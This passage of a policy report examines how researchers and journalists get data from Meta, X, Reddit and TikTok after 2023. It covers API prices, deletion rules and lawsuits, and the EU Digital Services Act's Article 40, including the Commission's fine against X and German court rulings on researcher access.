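| Minimum followers | Posts shut out | Where Meta has applied it on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 49 per cent | Personal accounts until November 2024, and downloads to this day |
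| 1,000 | 11 per cent | Personal accounts from November 2024 |
| 100 | 2 per cent | Personal accounts since November 2025 |

The figure of half is therefore out of date for what researchers can view. It may also have been too high under the older rules, since the calculation appears to count every account and Meta's changelog shows that business and creator accounts had no minimum for viewing. It is still a fair estimate of what researchers can't download as a spreadsheet, because the 25,000 minimum for downloads applies to all unverified Instagram accounts. The figure is based on one account with one mix of political content during an election, so the share could be quite different for other feeds.

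Researchers may also collect only 500,000 comments a week through the API. The ten most discussed posts in the study's feeds on Instagram and TikTok drew between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each, so downloading the comments on one such post could take more than six weeks. Users of the web tool may download ten spreadsheets a day with up to 100,000 results each, but five full ones use up the weekly allowance of 500,000 results.

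The API works only in two secure environments, which Meta's *Secure computing platforms* compares. What a researcher may keep depends on the environment and the subject.

| | Meta's own environment | University of Michigan's enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free | $371 a month, plus $1,000 to set up a new project |
| What researchers may take out | Code and charts, but not tables or summary statistics | Code, charts, tables and summary statistics, after review |
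| Deletion | Meta wipes saved output on the first of each month | Researchers delete removed posts every 180 days |

Researchers may not take the posts themselves out of either environment. Meta expected to add a review service to its own environment in early 2026. The University of Michigan's Social Media Archive (SOMAR) runs the other, an enclave that was free until this year. SOMAR had planned to charge from January, but the fees began in July, according to SOMAR (2026). A new team will pay $5,452 to use the enclave for a year, and must work without internet access or screenshots.

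The deletion rules don't apply to approved projects on systemic risks in the EU. A team that studies a German election may keep its records, while a team that uses the same data to study an American one may not. The second team can save its code and run it again, but posts that have since disappeared will be missing, and the results may change. On TikTok, Bekavac and Mayer found that 54 per cent of the political posts shown to their test account were still online when they last checked, compared with 79 per cent of the rest. If Meta's platforms lose political posts at a similar rate, a repeat study of an election would be missing many of the original posts.

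Outsiders find it hard to check research done in Meta's Content Library. Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024) reported on a trial from late 2023 in which testers found no way to show peer reviewers the underlying data. They also could not share an analysis with a colleague or load many common language-processing tools. Meta has since fixed part of this. Teams can now share notebooks, install approved models and save a snapshot of a search, but a journal's reviewers still need their own access to see the posts. Unlike some platforms, Meta does not ask to read manuscripts before publication.

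Researchers cannot work around some omissions. Instagram sends the browser data fields that the Library's API leaves out, and many of their names suggest that they record content warnings, fact-checks or limits on a post's distribution. Bekavac and Mayer could only infer this, because Meta doesn't document the fields. If they are right, a researcher can see that a false post got few views but not whether Meta had limited its distribution. The study also overstates the gap by counting all Stories, which vanish after a day, as missing from the Library. Since November 2024, the Library has included Stories that users keep as "highlights".

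### What newsrooms use instead

The paid services that Meta recommended in 2024 suit companies that monitor their brands, and small newsrooms can rarely afford them. Arbiter, a newer option, uses language models to collect and analyse posts from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and several other platforms. Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026) reports that Arbiter began taking on news organisations at the start of that year, including the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the Argentine fact-checkers Chequeado and the Philippine news site Rappler, and that users from more than 100 organisations have registered.

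Arbiter gets its posts from platforms' APIs, academic datasets and companies that scrape platforms. No platform owns Arbiter, so Meta can't break up its team as it did CrowdTangle's. Platforms can still close their APIs or charge more for them, and block or sue the scrapers.

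## Paid and closed APIs at Twitter/X and Reddit

Twitter ended free research access in 2023 and offered academics only its commercial plans, whereas Meta gave some researchers a free replacement when it closed CrowdTangle. Elon Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022, and he renamed it X in July 2023. Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits, still lets approved researchers use its API for free, but in 2023 it cut off Pushshift, an outside archive that many studies of the site relied on.

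### What was open before 2023

Twitter opened an API in 2006 and a version for academics in January 2021, which it announced in *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API* (Tornes, 2021). Master's students and more senior academics could collect 10 million tweets a month for free, twenty times the standard allowance, from an archive that went back to 2006. They needed a defined research question and a non-commercial purpose, and Twitter reviewed each application by hand. Undergraduates, independent researchers and non-profits got only the standard allowance. Researchers could also cheaply buy the Decahose, a live feed of one tweet in ten, which came to about a billion tweets a month by March 2023.

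*This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) points out that Twitter's archive left out all posts from accounts that their owners had closed or the company had banned, so anyone who started to study a propaganda network after its ban would have found nothing. Even so, academics had published more than 17,500 papers based on Twitter data since 2020, according to Stokel-Walker (2023) in *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone*.

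Reddit's API was free too, but it was poor at finding old posts. *PETLP* (2025) reports that a June 2023 collection from 18 current affairs subreddits returned very few posts more than about six months old. Pushshift filled that gap by copying Reddit's posts and comments and publishing the copies in monthly files. By 2019 it held 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments, going back to 2005. Academics, journalists and the volunteer moderators who run subreddits all used it.

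### Twitter's new price list

In early February 2023 Twitter said that free access to its API would end on 9 February. More than 83 organisations and 450 individuals signed a protest letter, according to the Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University. Computing's *Twitter confirms* reported that Twitter then told academics they could keep the same access for $100 a month. But the $100 plan published in March covered 10,000 tweets a month, a thousandth of the old academic allowance, according to Social Media Today's list. The free plan let users post tweets but not read them.

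At first, the next step up was the Enterprise plan, which started at $42,000 a month. In a letter published by Nieman Lab, researchers calculated that even the largest Enterprise package, at $210,000 a month, would supply a fifth as many tweets as the Decahose at about 400 times the price. In May Twitter added a $5,000-a-month Pro plan aimed at start-ups.

That month Twitter also told academics who would not pay for an Enterprise contract to "expunge all Twitter data stored and cached in your systems" and prove they had done so, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Demands Academics Who Won't Pay $42k/Month Delete Any Twitter Data* (2023). Deletion does more damage than a price rise, because a team that has deleted its data can't show critics the evidence for its published findings.

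Twitter had said it was looking for new ways to serve academics, but no research plan followed. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University, who had received Twitter funding for some of her earlier work, said in The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* that the platform had gone from one of the world's most accessible to "truly bottom of the barrel".

### What five million posts cost

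X later doubled the price of the Basic plan to $200 and raised its limit to 15,000 posts, as TechRadar's *X is ramping up the cost of its basic API tier* reported. In February 2026, X switched to charging customers for each item they retrieve. Users of the old free plan got a single $10 voucher, and only "for-good public utility apps" kept free access, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). X currently charges half a cent per post and one cent per user profile, so the voucher buys 2,000 posts. Pay-per-use customers can retrieve at most 3 million posts a month.

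Suppose a university team wants five million posts about vaccines from 2021.

| Terms | Price and monthly limit | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic access, until 2023 | Free, 10 million posts | Nothing | Under a month |
| Free plan, 2023 | Free, no reading | Not possible | Not possible |
| Basic plan, 2023 | $100, 10,000 posts | $50,000 | 500 months, or more than 41 years |
| Pro plan, 2023 | $5,000, 1 million posts | $25,000 | 5 months |
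| Smallest Enterprise package, 2023 | $42,000, 50 million posts | $42,000 | 1 month |
| Pay-per-use, late 2026 | $0.005 a post, 3 million posts | $25,000 | 2 billing periods |

The Basic row makes that plan look better than it was, since it did not include archive search. The wait is due to the limits, because X's computers could deliver the posts much faster. X's *Full-Archive Search Quickstart* lists a maximum of 500 posts per request and 300 requests every 15 minutes. At that rate, the whole collection would take a little over eight hours, so a team that began on the last day of one billing period could finish on the first day of the next.

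A large study costs the same as it did when the Pro plan appeared in 2023, but smaller studies have become much cheaper. A team that needs 50,000 old posts now pays $250. It used to need at least a month of the Pro plan, at $5,000, because only Pro and Enterprise customers could search the archive. Big commercial buyers paid lower rates than either kind of study, at least on the 2023 price list, where the smallest Enterprise package worked out at less than a tenth of a cent per post.

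X also charges for profiles and follower lists. If the five million posts came from a million accounts, the profiles would add $10,000. A full list of a politician's two million followers would cost $20,000. X returns up to 20 per cent of a customer's spending as credit with its sister company xAI, which helps only teams that want to use xAI's models.

Sampling is one way to reduce the cost. X charges a cent per request to count the posts that match a search, so a team could count the vaccine posts for each week of 2021 and then buy 50,000 from randomly chosen minutes. That would be enough to estimate what share of the posts contained a false claim, but not to find accounts that work together, since a sample of one post in a hundred would miss nearly all the pairs of posts that show the coordination.

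X's developer terms of April 2026 describe the new system as a plan for hobbyists, prototypes and small applications, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), so it is not obviously meant for researchers. The company also warns that its prices may change, which makes it hard to budget for a three-year grant.

### Reddit and the loss of Pushshift

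Reddit announced its own limits in April 2023. From 1 July, a registered program could make 100 requests a minute for free, and heavier users would pay $0.24 per 1,000 requests, according to *Reddit Rehab* (2025). Popular apps for reading Reddit, such as Apollo, which had about 900,000 daily users, could not afford the charge, and moderators organised boycotts. Fortune (2023) reported at the time of the announcement that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said researchers would keep free access.

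Soon after the announcement, however, Reddit cut off Pushshift. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research wrote to Huffman to object, saying that communities, journalists and thousands of academics used it. Pushshift, once an archive that any researcher could search, now runs a search tool open only to people who meet Reddit's criteria. Its access guide includes instructions for moderators who run their own scripts.

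Reddit defended the changes by saying that 98 per cent of apps could still use its API for free, according to Fortune (2023). This figure is a poor measure of the effect on research, because one service like Pushshift could support thousands of academics while counting as a single app.

Privacy was a better argument for Reddit's restrictions. Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* describes how Pushshift kept posts that users had deleted, made them ask separately for removal, and was slow to act when they did. Some people used it to read deleted posts. Someone who deletes a post about an abusive partner has a strong interest in keeping it deleted. But Reddit could have required prompt deletion as a condition of Pushshift's access and kept the archive open to researchers who accepted that condition.

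Reddit built a replacement, Reddit for Researchers, with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without exposing it. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reported "dozens of researchers" in the trial and described plans for an outside board to review applications. According to Snurb's notes, *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (2025), the researcher Ari Stillman said at a conference in October 2025 that the programme had failed to materialise. Both accounts may be fair, since the trial had places for only dozens of researchers from a community that had numbered in the thousands.

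Researchers must now get Reddit's approval before using its API. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* reserves its research terms for academics at accredited universities and members of the research programme, so it offers no separate route for journalists. Approved researchers may not keep data longer than their project needs and must repeat each search on the latest data, so that deleted posts drop out of the results.

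Two other clauses affect what researchers may study. Researchers may not use the data to train machine learning models without written approval, which as written covers even a small program that learns to recognise hate speech. They also may not infer sensitive facts about users, such as their health or political affiliation. That protects individuals, but a study of how left-wing and right-wing users talk to each other has to work out users' political affiliation.

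Even approved users get an incomplete record. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, part of a transparency index from a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, describes a search for every post containing "brexit", which the team ran twice, changing only the order of the results. The two searches returned different numbers of posts, and few posts appeared in both. The team also gathered more than 10,000 new posts in two hours, but that method collected only posts published after it started, so researchers can't use it to study an election that has already taken place.

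The same index scored X at 65 and Reddit at 62 in Brazil and the EU. X's data is fairly complete but expensive, while Reddit provides free data with many gaps.

### What happened to the research

Surveys give the most direct evidence of harm. When Twitter announced that it would charge for API access, researchers listed more than 250 projects that this would put at risk, but that was a forecast by people trying to stop the change. In a September 2023 survey for Reuters, 167 researchers reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled projects and 27 that had moved to another platform. These losses are real, but researchers whose work had suffered were probably more likely to reply.

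Some published papers record what the researchers had to leave out. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified advertisements by a data field that named the application used to post each tweet. Twitter withdrew both the field and the researchers' free access while they were still collecting data. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) used three datasets to study the informal polls that users post before elections. Because the academic API had closed, the researchers could work out users' political affiliation in only one dataset, so they based the paper mainly on polls from 2020 and could say less about 2016.

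Counts of papers are broader but harder to interpret. *RIP Twitter API*, a 2024 study by Ryan Murtfeldt and colleagues at the University of Washington, searched eight databases and found 27,453 studies that had used Twitter data since 2006. The annual number rose every year until 2023, when it fell by 13 per cent. The researchers expected a further fall, because most papers published in 2023 would have used data gathered before the closure.

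The 13 per cent can't be attributed to prices alone. Research on the pandemic had increased the number of Twitter studies, and that research may have been declining anyway. Some academics had left the platform after Musk took over, and others may have lost interest as users moved elsewhere. Counting papers also gives the same weight to one based on 5,000 posts as to one based on 50 million and, most importantly, leaves out studies that nobody started.

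*From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), which examines twenty years of papers from ICWSM, a leading conference on social media research, suggests how exposed the field was to these closures. Among papers on online communities, the weighted share that mentioned neither Reddit nor Twitter fell from 93 per cent in 2007–2011 to 44 per cent in the most recent period. By that measure, more than half of this research now mentions at least one of the two companies, which both tightened access in the same year. But a paper can mention Twitter without using its data, and a paper published in 2025 may rest on posts from 2021, so the figures don't show whether the closures had any effect.

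Many people who study Reddit still use old copies of its data. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) used a Pushshift dataset that ends in December 2022, which is adequate for studying the pandemic but can't be used for later periods. The researchers who run RedditMap.social, a website that maps how similar subreddits are to one another each month, wrote in *Here Be Livestreams* (2023) that the restrictions were hindering updates to the site.

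Others have built their own archives. Queensland University of Technology keeps one of Australian subreddits, with 6.7 million posts and more than 131 million comments, according to Fleet's *Exploring AusReddit*. An archive like this can support good national studies, but it can keep growing only with Reddit's permission.

Search engines are a poorer substitute. *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024) compared posts from Reddit and Twitter with Google's results for the same sites and concluded that the search results gave a biased picture. Search engines favor pages that people are likely to want, so their results are not a representative sample. The paper acknowledges that Twitter's old free feed of one tweet in a hundred was biased too, so sampling bias was already a problem in research on the platform.

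### Scraping bans and lawsuits

Researchers who can't afford X's prices take a legal risk if they scrape posts instead. In September 2023 X changed its terms of service to forbid scraping without its written consent. Since November 2024 the terms have also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks them by viewing more than a million posts in a day. If the vaccine team scraped its five million posts in one day, X could demand $75,000, three times what the posts cost through the API. Spreading the work over a week would keep the team below the threshold, but it would still break the terms. The clause also covers people who help others to break them.

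X has sued two groups that published critical findings. In July 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X based its claims largely on how the group got its data, alleging that it had scraped posts and used another organisation's login to a commercial monitoring service. X sought damages for advertising it said it had lost. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

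In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, which had published screenshots of big companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X said the group had set up an account to produce those pairings and that ordinary users hardly ever saw them. The method is open to question, because an account that follows only extremists and big brands can show that such pairings are possible but not how common they are. A federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the case in August 2024, and it was still unresolved in 2025. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 and blamed the cost of its legal battles.

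Most respondents to the Reuters survey feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of its data. The API's high price made this worse, because researchers who could not pay it were the most likely to collect data in ways that X could call a breach of contract.

### AI companies as the reason

Both companies had a real grievance against AI developers, who had trained models on other people's posts without paying. Huffman told the New York Times in 2023 that Reddit's archive was valuable and that "we don't need to give all of that value" to the world's largest companies for free. Reddit has since sold licences to Google and OpenAI, which confirms that the posts were worth a lot of money.

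An open archive also makes it hard to charge for the data. Meta trained its OPT language model, released in 2022, partly on Reddit posts from Pushshift. Reddit could hardly have sold the same posts to AI companies while Pushshift gave them away, and academics' promises not to train models would not have bound a company that downloaded the public files. This is the best argument for closing Pushshift in its old form. It doesn't justify making approved academics wait years for a working replacement, since Reddit's policy already forbids them to train models and Reddit can withdraw their access if they do.

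The AI argument is weaker for X. When Twitter ended free access, Musk blamed scammers and people who used bots to manipulate opinion. But Twitter had reviewed every academic applicant by hand, and academic access was mainly for reading tweets, whereas bots need to post them. Musk cited AI scraping in July 2023, when X limited how many posts each user could read. His AI company, xAI, trains its models on X's posts and bought X in March 2025. X therefore has a competitive reason to keep out other AI developers, but that reason doesn't apply to an academic who counts false claims about vaccines.

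The barriers stop academics as well as AI companies. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) describes four attempts to collect public posts from X: a Google search limited to the site, X's own internal interface, six copies of Nitter (an independent website for reading X without an account) and a scraping program. All four failed because of restrictions that X had introduced since 2023. The researchers used Reddit instead, where a public feed still worked without a login.

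In August 2025 Reddit also said it would block the Internet Archive, the non-profit library behind the Wayback Machine, from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archived copies. The Daily Dot cites a Pew Research Center study that found 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 are no longer available. A saved page is often a monitor's only proof that a moderator or an author changed something, and it comes from an organisation with no stake in the dispute.

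In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three scraping firms, alleging that they had evaded its technical protections to get copyrighted posts, SDNY Blog reported. The suit concerns posts taken from Google's search results, the same kind of source that *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* had tested as a substitute for API access. Reddit did not sue any academics, but if it wins, the firms that sell search results to universities may stop including Reddit.

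Meanwhile, paying customers have kept their access. Meltwater (2026), one of the paid services that Meta had suggested to newsrooms, announced in February 2026 that it had become an official Reddit data partner and would continue to use the site's enterprise API. A soft drinks company can therefore use Meltwater to follow what Reddit's users say about its products, while a reporter who wants to follow a rumour must get Reddit's approval or pay for a commercial service.

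Researchers have had little recourse beyond public pressure. In August 2024 Lofgren (2024), then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, pressed Reddit to give researchers better access. She noted that Reddit was not among the very large platforms that EU law requires to share data. X is one of those platforms, and the Rio de Janeiro laboratory applied to it under that law in October 2025. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter* reports that X rejected the request in December without giving a reason. The European Commission fined X the same month, partly for obstructing researchers.

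## The EU law that compels platforms to give researchers data

The Rio de Janeiro laboratory that X turned down in December 2025 had applied under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 40 gives researchers a legal right to data that platforms would otherwise release only at their own discretion. Researchers ask the platform for public data, and ask a national regulator to obtain data that isn't public. The right to public data has applied since August 2023, and applications for non-public data opened in October 2025.

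### Which platforms and which data

The duty applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists services from Meta, X, Google, LinkedIn and TikTok, shops such as Temu and Zalando, and several pornography sites. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT. It treats ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI services, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. X's duties began four months after its designation, so Reddit's should begin this month.

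Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The DSA's broad list of these risks includes illegal content, harm to elections and public debate, threats to public health, and damage to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The table compares the conditions for the two kinds of data, based on the text of Article 40 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

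| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based |
| Conditions | Independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, data security, a request no larger than the research needs | The same, plus affiliation to a research organisation and a promise to publish the results free of charge |
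| Purpose | To understand systemic risks in the EU | The same, or to judge whether a platform's measures against them work |
| Examples | Posts, comments, numbers of likes | What individual users saw, tests of new features, records of removed posts |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision |

Non-public data could fill gaps in Meta's Content Library. For example, a researcher could use paragraph 4 to request records of which posts Meta had shown to fewer people.

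### How to apply for non-public data

Paragraph 4 could not operate until the Commission had set out the application procedure, which it did in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025).

1. The researcher works out what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues that describe their data, but the catalogues need not be complete, and she may ask for things they don't mention.
2. She applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in her own country or to the one where the platform is based. The second always makes the decision. In 2025 that was Ireland's media regulator for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025).
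3. Within 80 working days the regulator either sends the platform a formal request for the data or tells her why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.
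5. A platform that still objects can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part.
6. The platform provides the data on the regulator's terms, which may require the researcher to work in a secure environment.

If the regulator and the platform use all the time they are allowed, steps 3 to 5 last about 33 weeks, so anyone who wants to study an election this way has to apply long before the campaign starts. But researchers get better terms than most platforms offer voluntarily. A platform may not restrict the software they use or make them delete data unless the regulator included that in the request.

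Regulators had received only 49 applications for data under Article 40 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). They had already refused one team, whose members had published research on Article 40. The Irish regulator found on 19 February that the team's request for TikTok data failed five of the seven conditions. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team had not said enough about its independence, its security measures, why it wanted that data and that period, or what it would publish.

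In mid-September Bruns reported that regulators had not approved a single application. The deadline of 80 working days had passed by then, even for applications submitted in May, so the regulators must have refused the 49 applications, extended the deadline or still been asking for more information. Weller described several rounds of questions before a regulator would consider approval. Some caution is reasonable in the first cases, because the data can include what named people read and watched. But an application must also include a security plan, a legal basis for using personal data and usually a data protection assessment. A team that wants to compare three platforms must submit three applications.

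Better paperwork can't solve a further problem, noted in *The Great Data Standoff*: researchers have to specify the data they want without knowing what a platform holds. The catalogues should help, but Weller called them underdeveloped and superficial.

### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was over researchers' access to data. The rest was for the blue checkmarks that X sells, which the Commission considers deceptive, and for an advertising archive that barely worked. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) is addressed to Elon Musk personally and to three companies. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a copy in January 2026, and the Commission released its own version in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*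 (2026).

X first approved a researcher on 26 January 2024, five months after its duties began, according to Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026), Marsh and Seiling found in the published text that X's acceptance rate was 4.7 per cent as of May 2024. The Commission examined four failures.

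| Subject | What the Commission found | X's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | X turned away researchers outside the EU and read "systemic risk" too narrowly. | Its reading of the conditions was justified. |
| Handling of applications | Three part-time staff reviewed them. Some applicants waited over a month for a reply, or answered questions on one point and were refused on another. | It gave every applicant reasons and replied quickly. |
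| Volume and duration | One million posts a month was too few. Access for six months was not a breach. | Its limits were adequate, and Twitter's old academic programme was an irrelevant comparison. |
| Independent collection | X's terms forbade scraping. | It did not forbid qualified researchers to scrape, and the DSA lets platforms ban scraping anyway. |

The Commission had criticised the length of access in its preliminary findings but dropped that criticism in the final decision. The limit on volume mattered more. The team in the previous section that wanted five million posts about vaccines would have spent five of its six months collecting them.

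X's strongest defence was that it had balanced researchers' interests against its own when the Commission had issued no guidance. This is somewhat persuasive on eligibility, because paragraph 12 covers researchers who use the data "solely" for research on risks in the EU, and a cautious lawyer could read that word strictly. But X did not need guidance to set up a procedure or reply to emails. For the first months, it pointed to an email address that it had not publicised and through which it never approved anyone.

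### What the decision settles

Marsh and Seiling draw four main conclusions from the decision.

- **Cost.** Eligible researchers get public data free of charge. The access that X gave the few it approved was equivalent to a plan it sold for $5,000 a month.
- **Affiliation.** Researchers need no university or other institution behind them to get public data.
- **Location.** They may live outside the EU. If personal data leaves the EU as a result, X must make sure that the transfer is lawful.
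- **Scraping.** X may not forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data, and they don't have to ask first, because waiting for permission could itself be an undue delay. If X detects and blocks them, they have to show that they are eligible.

The Commission also rejected X's claim that research must be "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU. A project may study elections around the world if that helps explain how someone might interfere with European ones. The decision binds only X, which has challenged it in the EU's courts, but other platforms can expect the Commission to read the law the same way.

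### Researchers in court

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit that studies online debate around elections, has sued X twice. It filed the first case with the Society for Civil Rights, a German litigation group, on 4 February 2025, shortly before Germany's federal election. Less than 72 hours later, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide the data (Euronews, 2025). DRI later lost the case because it had waited too long before going to court, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by staff of the two organisations that brought the case.

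For its next project, on Hungary's 2026 election, DRI gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same court held that German courts had no jurisdiction because X's European company is in Ireland. On 17 February 2026 the Berlin appeal court overturned that ruling and ordered X to give DRI access through its API until 30 June, without a limit on volume.

X had argued that only individuals can be researchers, and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The court rejected both arguments. It also held that Article 40 gives researchers a right of their own, which they can enforce without waiting for the Commission. It ruled that refusing access is a kind of civil wrong, which allowed DRI to sue in Germany. The judgment is final, according to *Data access under the DSA* by Hausfeld, DRI's law firm. Other German courts don't have to follow it,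 though in practice they often do.

A court can therefore be much faster than the Commission, which took almost two years from opening its case against X to fining the company. But X's agreement covers only this one project, so the next group it refuses will have to bring its own case.

### A charity outside the EU

Suppose a charity in Moldova, which is not in the EU, wants to study a Romanian election. It has five staff and no link to a university, and it asks X for public posts that mention the candidates. (The charity is invented.)

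The organization's location and lack of a university affiliation don't disqualify it. It must also be independent of commercial interests, and it meets that condition if it lives on grants. If it also sold reports to campaign consultants, X would have a fair reason to refuse access. It must disclose who pays for the research, but Article 40 doesn't exclude any kind of donor, so a grant from an embassy would not disqualify it.

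The charity has to describe who can open the files, how it stores them and how it will protect the people who wrote the posts. The Berlin court accepted such a description from DRI. The charity must also ask for no more data than it needs. A request for every post in Romanian since 2015 would be hard to justify. DRI's request covered about three months before the vote and three months after it, and the court found this proportionate.

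The last condition is the purpose of the research. Elections are on the DSA's list of risks, and Romania is in the EU, so the project qualifies. The charity could add posts about Moldova's own elections if it suspected that the same network of fake accounts was active in both countries. If it wanted to study only Moldova's elections, X could lawfully refuse.

X should therefore grant the request. If X refuses, the charity can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission, but the Commission won't rule on individual cases, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Going to court would be harder than it was for DRI, which could sue where it did its research. A Moldovan charity would probably have to sue in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. The charity could not get non-public data unless it counted as a research organisation or worked through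 one.

### X's promises since the fine

X had 90 working days to correct its failures on researcher access (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Its first proposals were inadequate, and the Commission accepted a revised plan in mid-July 2026. Under that plan, X will screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge, and change its terms so they no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit.

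The national regulators, who advise the Commission through a joint board, had considered X's plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit itself. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, identify several gaps in X's plan. X promises "appropriate volumes" of data but gives no figure. Neither the DSA nor the plan defines "publicly accessible", so X can decide which posts count. The new terms will stop forbidding scraping, but X could still block scrapers by technical means. An auditor might also check only that X has an application form and a fee waiver. Bekavac and Palmieri want the audit to compare what X's API delivers with what users see on their screens, a comparison Bekavac has already made for Instagram and TikTok.

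In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) suspects that X made its promises to avoid daily fines. He also objects to the commitment that eligible researchers will not be "excluded in error", because the wording implies that the earlier rejections were honest mistakes.

There is no good evidence yet that access to X has improved. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and the audit comes after that. The best independent record is a tracker run by the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German research project where applicants report their results. When Samuel wrote in late July, X had not given direct access to anyone in the tracker. It had refused some applicants and kept asking others follow-up questions.

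### Meta and TikTok

*Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* reports that, in the same tracker, TikTok had approved 11 of 13 applications, while X had rejected 11 of 23. Researchers report their results voluntarily, and the tracker's coordinator thinks the true rejection rate is higher.

The Commission also looks at what researchers receive once a platform lets them in. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had both failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's suspicions, and the company can then reply, offer binding commitments or wait for a final decision.

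Neither the TikTok case nor the Meta case has been settled on researcher access. TikTok's binding commitments of December 2025 concerned its archive of advertisements, and the investigation into data access stayed open, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta's commitments of 30 November 2026 cover how users report illegal content and contest moderation, as the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* explains. They don't cover researcher access. Only AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, has settled with the Commission on researcher access, and its commitments became binding in June 2025.

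Bekavac and Palmieri found that TikTok's research API supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser. Meta has widened its definition of public content in steps, but it made each change on its own and could reverse it. Democracy Reporting International (2025) asked the Commission to review whether Meta's and TikTok's terms were proportionate. It also described LinkedIn's arrangements as so vague that applicants could not tell which service they were applying to use.

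### Objections to the law

While the Commission was drafting the rules on non-public data, platforms objected on privacy grounds, arguing that researchers could not be trusted with such sensitive material. The objection is weak for public posts, which X sold to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. A file of political posts with their authors' names could still help someone harass the authors, whoever holds the file. That is a reason to require secure storage, as Article 40 does.

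The objection is much stronger for non-public data. A record of everything a teenager watched on TikTok can reveal an illness or her sexuality, and she never chose to make that record public. Regulators can require secure environments, and they decide each request separately. These safeguards protect users, but they are also a large part of why nobody had received any data by September.

Article 40 requires platforms to serve researchers without payment. The extra cost is small for public data, since X, for example, already runs an API for its customers. Non-public data takes more work, because a platform has to extract it, document it and perhaps host a secure environment. Platforms can't cite cost as a reason to ask for a request to be changed. The burden has been light so far, with 49 applications in almost seven months spread over several of the world's largest companies, but it would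 grow if approvals became routine.

The law lets platforms object that a data request would expose trade secrets. This is a legitimate worry, because a competitor could learn a great deal from the tests TikTok uses to tune its recommendations. A platform that objects must offer other data that would still serve the research. The regulator then considers how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether secure access would prevent it. Commercial considerations can change how a platform provides data but can't justify an automatic refusal. Platforms have more standing than researchers in these disputes, since they can demand mediation, while researchers join only if the regulator invites them.

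When the House Judiciary Committee's Republicans published the X decision, they called it "the EU's full secret censorship decision" and said that the EU wanted X's internal data. Marsh and Seiling reply that the decision concerns only data that anyone could see on X or buy from it. None of the three breaches involved X refusing to remove a post, and Article 40 does not let researchers have anything taken down.

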